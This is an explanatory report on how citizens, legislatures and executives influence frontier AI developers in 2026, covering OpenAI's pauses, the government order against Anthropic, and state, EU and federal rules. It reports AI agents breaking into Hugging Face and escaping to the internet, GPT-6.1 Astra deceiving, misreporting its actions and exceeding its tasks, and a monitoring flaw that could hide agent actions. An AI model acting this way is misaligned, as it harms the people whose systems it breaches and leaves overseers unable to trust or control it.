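# Public influence over frontier AI development: how it is exercised, how it is lost and how it is measured

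## Who decides what frontier AI companies build, and what counts as public influence

Public influence over frontier AI is the ability of citizens, civil society or elected bodies to change the decisions of frontier AI developers. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Outsiders can try to influence their decisions through law, elections, local permits, labour, ownership, courts and public consultation, and these channels differ greatly in strength.

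On CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who had elected him and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Fortune, 2025). CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* quotes him as "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people make these decisions. It also reports that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety. A clip of the exchange spread again in November 2026. Townhall, a conservative American site, mistook it for a new interview and argued that nobody should have elected the two men, since they already answer to the market and to a government that regulates the effects of what they build.

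### Development decisions and who takes them

A development decision is a choice about what to train, at what scale and pace, with what safeguards, and whether to release, delay or stop. OpenAI's publications partly show who makes these decisions there. The company's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for models that could cause severe harm, sets two thresholds of dangerous capability. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use. Since the group only recommends, top management presumably makes the final decision, although OpenAI's 2026 announcements use "we" without identifying an individual decision-maker.

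| Development decision | Who takes it at OpenAI | Instance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Top management (inferred) | On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large run that it had held back |
| Set scale and pace | Top management (inferred) | OpenAI slowed the scaling of its training over the summer |
| Choose safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; top management decides (inferred) | OpenAI added monitoring that costs roughly 20% of the computing power it watches over |
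| Use a model internally | Top management (inferred), under the rule for Critical models | From 7 August OpenAI required monitoring whenever its model Astra used tools |
| Release | Top management (inferred), under the framework's thresholds | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September |
| Pause | Safety, security and research teams for a single activity; top management (inferred) for anything wider | OpenAI paused training twice |

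Staff below the top leadership have their clearest authority over pauses. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), three teams receive an alert when monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and they are supposed to halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Boards and shareholders sit above management and have their own powers. Outside experts are also involved. When OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra on 7 August, it promised to test the model with government agencies and AI safety organisations, which gives those bodies information but no vote.

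### Power, influence and the counterfactual test

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his will "despite resistance". In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt this definition to say that an actor has power if it can bring about the results it wants, "including over the resistance of others". The word "including" broadens the definition to cover an actor who prevails when nobody resists. A developer therefore has power over the release of its next model even if no one objects. Stead and Hobbs use the definition in a larger argument about extreme concentration of power through AI, but it applies equally well to a single company's decision.

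Public influence is the power that people outside a frontier AI company have over its decisions. They have influenced a decision if the company would have decided differently without them. A regulator that demands a safety test the company had already scheduled has not influenced the decision to run it. But if a company drops a release because it expects a legislature to punish it, the legislature has influenced that decision, even without holding a vote.

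The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a company would have decided under other circumstances. The evidence has to be indirect: the reasons the company gives, the order of events, what it gave up, and what rivals did without the same pressure. Companies also have motives to misstate their reasons, such as presenting a forced concession as their own idea or claiming that something they already wanted to do was a response to the public. A law that requires what a company would have done anyway doesn't change the decision, but it would have bound the company if it had changed its mind. Someone can therefore hold influence without having exercised it in a given case. The definition of public influence concerns influence that someone holds, but a case study can usually show only influence that was exercised.

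None of this settles how much influence the public ought to have. Townhall mainly argues that a vote can supply legitimacy without competence, and that frightened voters would block most inventions. That argument is about whether more public influence would be good, and people who accept or reject it may still want to know how much influence the public has now.

Influence is binding if the developer is legally or practically unable to ignore it, and advisory if the developer can choose whether to accept it. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the reasons for the order and called it a probable misunderstanding, but the company complied by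 disabling both models for every customer. This is an unusually clear case of binding influence because Anthropic wanted to keep the models online and would probably have done so without the order.

Pressure on a company does not count as public influence unless it changes the company's decision. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its model Claude without certain limits, including a ban on use in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then banned the company's technology from all federal use, and the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, labelled it a supply chain risk. When Amodei called these measures retaliatory in CBS News' *AI company Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, the company still had not given way, so the government had penalised it without getting the decision it wanted.

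A developer's own promises do not give the public binding influence either, because the developer can withdraw them. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could be less safe (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). That reasoning may be sound, but Anthropic made the judgment itself.

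### Four conditions

An outsider who wants to change a development decision needs four things, and the decision stands as it was if any of them is missing:

- **Information.** The outsider knows that the decision is pending, or has happened, and what is at stake in it.
- **A channel.** Some procedure or place exists in which to act: a statute, a vote, a permit hearing, a contract, a lawsuit.
- **Leverage.** The developer needs something that the outsider can withhold, or fears something that the outsider can impose.
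- **Time.** Enough of it remains to act before the decision takes effect, or the decision can still be reversed.

Plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. A legislature with unlimited legal authority has no influence over a training run if it learns about the run a month after it ended. The time available to act also depends on the decision. The government could suspend access to Fable 5 after its release because the model ran on Anthropic's service. But a failure during training can hurt outsiders before there is a release to block, as happened in the summer of 2026.

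### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI shut down a training service on 20 July after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model in development.

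The public learned of the two-week pause on 18 August, from a post that described it in the past tense. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but OpenAI said it had not paused all research, training or customer-facing products. The company restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release under the framework.

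A second pause began within weeks, on about 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping (Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

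Outsiders knew only what OpenAI chose to tell them, when it chose to. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), in The Straits Times, reported that training had restarted on 1 October, which became public only on 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes and so, despite their inside access, had to rely on the company's word.

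OpenAI made the decisions and set the standard for them. The company wrote the thresholds, ran the tests, judged the results and announced in August that it would revise the framework. It has promised to slow or stop development whenever it finds an unacceptable safety risk, but OpenAI judges whether such a risk exists. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for a "seemingly unilateral" choice but finds it worrying that the choice was the company's to make.

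Outsiders could possibly have required or forbidden the release, but the case is much weaker for the training runs. The June order against Anthropic was an export control directive from the Commerce Department, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known American use of export control authority of its kind. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government had also asked OpenAI to restrict an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The executive therefore had one tested means of keeping a model from the market, besides making requests. As for training, an order about access by foreign nationals would apply to a developer's foreign staff and might disrupt training that way, but the June order targeted models already on sale. In August the administration was still working out a process for evaluating models before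 release, and companies did not yet know how long a review would take or who would conduct it.

By the counterfactual test, there is little sign that the public changed anything here. Every reason OpenAI gave concerned its own test results and security failures. The prospect of federal review and embarrassment over the Hugging Face break-in may have influenced the company, but no published evidence shows that either changed a decision. Market pressure, which Townhall offers as the proper check, worked at least partly against the delay. Jackson notes that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, though he also sees signs that the talk of danger unsettled investors. A larger weakness of the market as a check is that only customers can withdraw their business. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any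 that had never bought from it had no such leverage.

### Control in companies and control in an executive

Concentration of control is the degree to which a few people or organisations can make development decisions without the consent of others. In the OpenAI case those people were inside a company, but they can also be in a national executive, as in the order against Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Eighteen days later the company announced that the government had relaxed the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called this outcome a fragile truce. The administration had a channel, leverage and time. Citizens had almost no information about why it acted, and no part in the decision beyond having elected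 a president. Anthropic itself held that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

Executive pressure can be even harder to see. In November 2026 Trump told 60 Minutes that the head of a large AI company had been warned to prepare for prison and had then "completely changed everything". He would not name the man. SMARTmania's *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc“*, a Czech report on the interview, notes that nobody has confirmed the story and no legal proceedings are known. If the story is true, a threat changed a developer's conduct, and the public cannot find out what changed or whether it was an improvement.

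Since October the executive branch has been building a more regular system. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October, coordinates federal AI policy under four officials, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). It has 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton has said the force is considering mandatory incident reports from developers. Such reports would improve the first of the four conditions, at least for officials. The commitments that developers signed at the White House in September remain voluntary.

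Whether such powers reduce concentration depends on their form. If a release needs the agreement of both the developer and a public authority, more people must consent than before, and control is less concentrated. If an executive can order a developer to release a model as well as withhold it, or to drop a safeguard as well as add one, one small group has merely replaced another. In 2026 the US executive both punished Anthropic for restricting the use of a model and, some months later, forced the company to withdraw two. In September, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that a single government could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could", and that he would prefer some form of joint oversight by several democratically elected governments.

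## What laws let public authorities know, demand and stop

The law can give a public authority three kinds of power over a frontier AI developer: to know what the company is doing, through disclosures, incident reports and audits; to demand something of it, such as a safeguard, a correction or a fine; and to stop a release or a training run. The first power matters to the other two because officials can't demand a remedy for a fault they don't know about. A legislature can still grant the first alone, as American states have mostly done.

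Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. The first, California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its official text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

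All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each release, but the main penalty clauses name only large ones.

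In September 2026 California added two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 provides for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risk (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models of every size and puts heavier duties on those with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

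| Law | Threshold | Know | Demand | Stop | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, release reports, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports within 15 days | That the developer follow its own framework | No power | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As in California | No development or deployment without a filed statement | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | 1 January 2027 |
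| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | As in California | As in New York | As in New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek state designation | Yearly reports from designated auditors | Nothing from developers | No power | Loss of designation | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells a covered AI audit | Register of auditors | Independence standards for auditors | Bars unregistered auditors, not models | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | 1 January 2029 |
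| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; heavier duties above 10^25 operations | Documents, serious-incident reports, access to evaluate a model | Compliance and risk-reduction measures | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

### What officials learn, and when

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. It must also publish a report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" the release. The developer can therefore publish the report at the same time as the model, which leaves outsiders no time to act on the information before the release.

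Under California's SB 53, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. This is the only regular report the law requires officials to receive before a model's release. A developer in California may choose another reasonable schedule on its own, but in New York and Illinois the authority must agree to the change.

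Citizens see much less, because all three states exempt these summaries and the incident reports from public-records law. Instead, the public gets a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, describes a more open arrangement from her earlier work on car safety. After a crisis over Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles, she helped Congress create a database of the deaths and injuries that companies had to report, so that both regulators and the public could spot a pattern early. California's legislators justified secrecy in SB 53 on the grounds that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. A detailed account of how a model got past its monitors might help someone do it again.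 The argument is weaker for withholding the mere fact that an incident took place, which the law also does by keeping individual reports from the public.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", two of which involve death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nothing published about the break-in suggests harm of that kind. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the conduct demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the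 time, and it is arguable whether a test of hacking counts as an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer.

If the break-in qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, SB 53 gave the company until 4 August to report it. The 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois would have required a report by about 23 July. In all three states, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours. Even the fastest of these reports comes after the event, so it can inform only later decisions.

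Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an annual independent audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference between them. Each large developer must hire an outside auditor, who gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

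The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for audits of their financial accounts. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Because the developer writes its own framework, a company that faithfully followed a weak one could pass.

### What officials can demand

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. This changes the legal status of documents such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which companies once wrote as voluntary policy. California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaching a commitment as long as that commitment remains in its framework.

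The developer can, however, rewrite the promise. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" risk thresholds, safeguards and outside testing, but it sets no particular threshold and requires no particular safeguard. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and no official can refuse the change. Such a rule permits changes like Anthropic's withdrawal in February 2026 of its commitment to pause training, provided the company explains them.

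The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer counts as large only once its revenue reaches $500 million, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. New York and Illinois raise the cap to $3 million for later violations. A breach might cost more than the cap because courts could count several violations and a lawsuit brings legal costs, as well as bad publicity. But a company that expected to earn billions from a release would not hold it back over the fine alone. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties.

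New York's law could become stronger over time because it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. The New York State Senate text expressly lets the office consider further reporting and publication requirements, which would allow officials to learn more without returning to the legislature. This provision doesn't give them the power to order specific safeguards.

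The EU's powers are considerably stronger. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from a model's provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, with access that can extend to the source code. It can then request under Article 93 that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that ignores a request, by up to €600 million if the provider has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. The Commission may open a dialogue with the provider before it makes a request, and it can make commitments from that dialogue binding.

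### Which laws reach a decision before deployment

None of these laws requires a developer to get a public authority's approval before training or releasing a model. The clause that looks most like a licence is in New York's law, which bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. Illinois has a nearly identical clause. Because both clauses cover development, they apply to a training run within the state before any release.

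But the statement contains the company's name, addresses, principal owners and contact people, and nothing about what the model can do. The law doesn't let the office reject a complete filing on the ground that the model is dangerous. A developer that ignores the duty faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission can learn of some models before their training ends. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's power to restrict or recall models is a power over products. It can badly hurt a developer by closing a large market, and that prospect may influence earlier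 choices, but it does not give the Commission direct control over training.

The only order known to have taken frontier models off the market in the United States is the June 2026 export control directive to Anthropic, which was not based on AI law. The federal executive issued it without any procedure comparable to those in state AI laws, which have published definitions and penalties but include no power to stop a model.

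### How bills lose provisions on the way to becoming law

Both California and New York came close to stronger laws. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The Hill's *Newsom signs new AI rules* describes it as a much stricter bill that sought to require safety testing before release and hold developers accountable for potential harm. Before training a model, developers would also have needed the ability to shut it down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. SB 53 followed a year later, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two.

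New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. This would have given the state a power to stop deployment, though the developer would have judged the risk first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December and negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended law drops the prohibition and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of the original amounts. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's but kept several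 of New York's own provisions.

Smaller losses are easy to trace by comparing drafts. In January 2026, SB 813 would still have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The final law gives the work to an existing agency and states that developers don't have to hire a designated auditor. A developer that hires one can use the audit as relevant evidence in court, but the audit doesn't settle the case. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit, according to its digest. The bill's start date also moved from 2027 to 2029.

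These changes could each have an innocent explanation. A new commission costs money, and a 12-month ban might deter the few people able to audit a frontier model. Lobbying, meaning paid or organised efforts to persuade lawmakers, is also open to more than one side. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists three advocacy groups as sponsors of the state law: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. In Illinois, the Daily Herald reports, later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic and Secure AI. They clarified who may audit, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens, but they kept the audit. Under the resulting schedule, according to Wilson Sonsini, most provisions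 take effect in January 2027, and the framework and audits follow a year later.

Regulatory capture is a different problem, which starts after a law has passed. A captured regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, often without corruption, because it depends on that industry for expertise, information or its staff's next jobs. The new laws leave some room for capture. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. New York and Illinois charge the cost of enforcement to the handful of large frontier developers, although a displeased company can't legally stop paying. It is too early to know whether capture will follow, because New York's law has not taken effect and the first audits in Illinois are more than a year away.

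### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's legislature has retreated far from the AI Act it passed in 2024. The act covered systems that make or shape important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. Unlike the frontier laws, it did not concern the training of the most capable models. It did give the state powers to know and to demand, by requiring companies to assess the impact of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

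Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and asked lawmakers to revise it. In 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. MacCleery wrote in March 2026 that the Act had just been "stripped down to the studs". By her account, it lost the duty of care and the ban on algorithmic discrimination, as well as the impact assessments that would have shown officials where to apply them.

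She adds that more than 150 industry lobbyists "apparently" worked to gut the law, but does not explain who counted them or how. The figure is plausible as a measure of interest, since Colorado requires lobbyists to disclose the bills they work on. However, a lobbyist who discloses work on a bill may oppose it, support it, want it amended or merely be watching it for a client, so a count of disclosures would not establish that 150 people had pushed in one direction. The figure is best treated as an unverified sign of heavy lobbying. The Colorado legislature has 100 members, so the number, if right, amounts to about three lobbyists for every two legislators.

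Better evidence that the pressure was real comes from State Senator Julie Gonzales, who told the chamber that all 35 senators had "witnessed the stunning brunt of AI leverage". She was speaking as a critic, however, and lobbying was not the only cause. The governor had wanted changes from the beginning, and President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws criticised Colorado's by name. Nobody can say which of these would have been enough alone. The delay probably mattered most. A law that has not taken effect has no record of success to defend and no officials who rely on it, and every postponement gives its opponents another legislative session in which to reopen the text. Illinois has left a similar interval before its audits begin.

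### Federal preemption

A federal law can override state laws without the states' consent. This is called federal preemption, and its supporters in Washington have tried several ways to achieve it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can start such lawsuits and attach conditions to some federal money, but it can't repeal a state law.

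On 20 March 2026 the White House urged Congress, in a national framework, to preempt state laws. According to MacCleery, it also advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator but to rely on existing sectoral rules and "industry-led standards", and it warned against open-ended liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn had a draft bill of nearly 300 pages, and Representative Jay Obernolte was working on another. No such statute had displaced the state frontier laws by the elections of November 2026. California's was in force, and New York's was due to begin in January.

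The case for federal preemption is partly about compliance costs. A company trains a model once and offers it in every state. If each state sets its own deadlines, forms and audit rules, the company has to pay lawyers to reconcile them, and that cost burdens a small developer more than a large one. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork". There is also a democratic argument. When California's legislature sets terms for a model used in Texas, Texans are subject to rules made by legislators they can't vote out, whereas Congress represents both states.

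The cost argument is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. The three statutes apply only to models above a very high computing threshold and put most duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they barely affect small developers. Their definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms are also nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The laws still differ in some ways, such as whether developers have 15 days or 72 hours to report an incident, but a developer can satisfy all three states by meeting the shortest deadline.

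SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own, though New York still requires copies. The Illinois General Assembly allowed this only if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

MacCleery replies to the patchwork argument by comparing it to campaigns by the tobacco and gun industries, which, she writes, complained of conflicting state laws while making sure that the federal substitute did little or nothing. The comparison assumes bad motives, which are hard to prove, but her objection to an empty federal substitute doesn't depend on them. Saving companies the cost of complying with several rules is a reason to adopt one national rule, but preempting state laws without adopting one leaves no rule at all. Congress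 could also set a minimum and let states exceed it. Companies would still bear some of the cost of complying with different state laws, but each state could act when the federal government will not.

State officials call for more than state action. When Newsom signed the two auditor laws, he said AI demands "sustained action from every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was leading because the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to act, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

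States resist federal attempts to override their AI laws, but they override local ones themselves. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted from 2025 onwards on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. The argument is the same at both levels, that a single product should have a single rule. Each time authority moves to a higher level of government, citizens have fewer places to win a binding rule, and losing in the remaining place matters more.

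### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Voluntary commitments have filled part of the gap. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As the Associated Press and Forbes reported, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force, so breaking it is not in itself an offence.

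The accord's terms overlap with Illinois's audit rule, and it arrived more than a year before that rule begins. The Illinois statute lists what the auditor must examine, requires the company to publish the findings and lets the attorney general seek a fine if there is no audit. The accord is voluntary, so if a company doesn't keep to it, the government can complain or use some other power it holds over the company.

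Embedded evaluators could see more than either. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with continuing access might learn of a problem during training, a stage for which the American statutes require only summaries. In the pilot review of OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a serious flaw in the monitoring but had to rely on the company's account of the repair.

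A developer can decide which evaluators to admit, what they may see and whether their access continues. Evaluators who want to keep that access have a reason to soften their criticism, though a reputation for doing so would soon make their work of little use to anyone. Under the definitions used here, these evaluators have advisory influence, but they know more than officials with binding powers do.

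A voluntary commitment can gain some legal force indirectly. If a large developer includes its promise to admit evaluators in its SB 53 framework, breaking that promise violates California law for as long as it remains in the framework. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Making voluntary commitments binding more directly would require Congress to act. *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks*, a Business Times article by a former UNESCO official, argues that Congress should make the September commitments legally enforceable, along with the provisions for voluntary government access to models that Trump set out in a June executive order.

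### Inquiries by agencies and legislators

Authorities can also learn things through inquiries, which need no new statute and can cover matters that reporting forms don't cover. An agency with compulsory powers can demand documents and ask a court to enforce the demand. A legislative committee can issue subpoenas and embarrass witnesses in public.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, is conducting the broadest known inquiry. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so whatever the companies have handed over remains with the agency, and by early October the public knew little more than that the inquiry existed.

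In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a narrower inquiry into OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in. Such an inquiry can put a company's answers on the public record, but press reports up to early October mentioned no findings. There was also no sign that either inquiry had changed a development decision, though companies under investigation may become more cautious in ways that outsiders never see.

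A contributor to The Business Times reports that Australia has also launched an investigation into hacking by AI agents, but complains that the incidents have otherwise had no consequences. An Australian hearing has taken up one of them, the breach of the country's Medicare portal. A hearing can establish how a public service failed and who should repair it, but it has much less influence over training or testing decisions made in another country, where Australia has no permit or licence it could refuse or suspend.

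So far, the fullest accounts of the 2026 incidents have come from OpenAI and from reviewers it gave access to. This is partly because the company can work faster, since it already has the logs, while an inquiry has to frame its questions and negotiate over documents. As a result, legislators start from an account whose scope the company helped to set. Compulsory powers are most useful for checking that account against the original records.

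### What the new Congress plans

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control of its inquiries in January 2027. The majority party chairs the committees and largely controls their subpoenas, so Hawley, a Republican, will then need Democratic cooperation to compel testimony or documents.

Several bills would extend what federal authorities can know. The Business Times contributor lists a proposal by Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim for a safety board in the Department of Commerce with access to models before their release. That access would give the board information early enough to matter, but its leverage would depend on what it could do about a model it disliked. Bernie Sanders has called for a Cabinet-level office to oversee AI development. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration to evaluate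 frontier models before release. The FDA generally has to approve a new drug before anyone may sell it, so an agency that followed the same model closely would have the power to stop a release.

Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley would instead classify AI systems as products, which makes it easier for injured people to claim damages. The threat of a claim can discourage a reckless release without any official having to judge the model in advance. Liability works best where harm can be traced to one company that can afford to pay, and worst for a catastrophe. Durbin did not seek re-election, so the proposal needs a new Democratic sponsor. Mark Kelly's bill would tax large companies to help workers through the transition to AI, which may be worthwhile but does not address decisions about AI development.

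The contributor herself would go further and pause development of the most advanced models until Congress settles who is liable when they cause harm. She overstates when she argues that no other sector lets private companies judge for themselves whether their products are safe to release. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, though against federal safety standards they do not write, and the regulator can order a recall if a vehicle proves defective.

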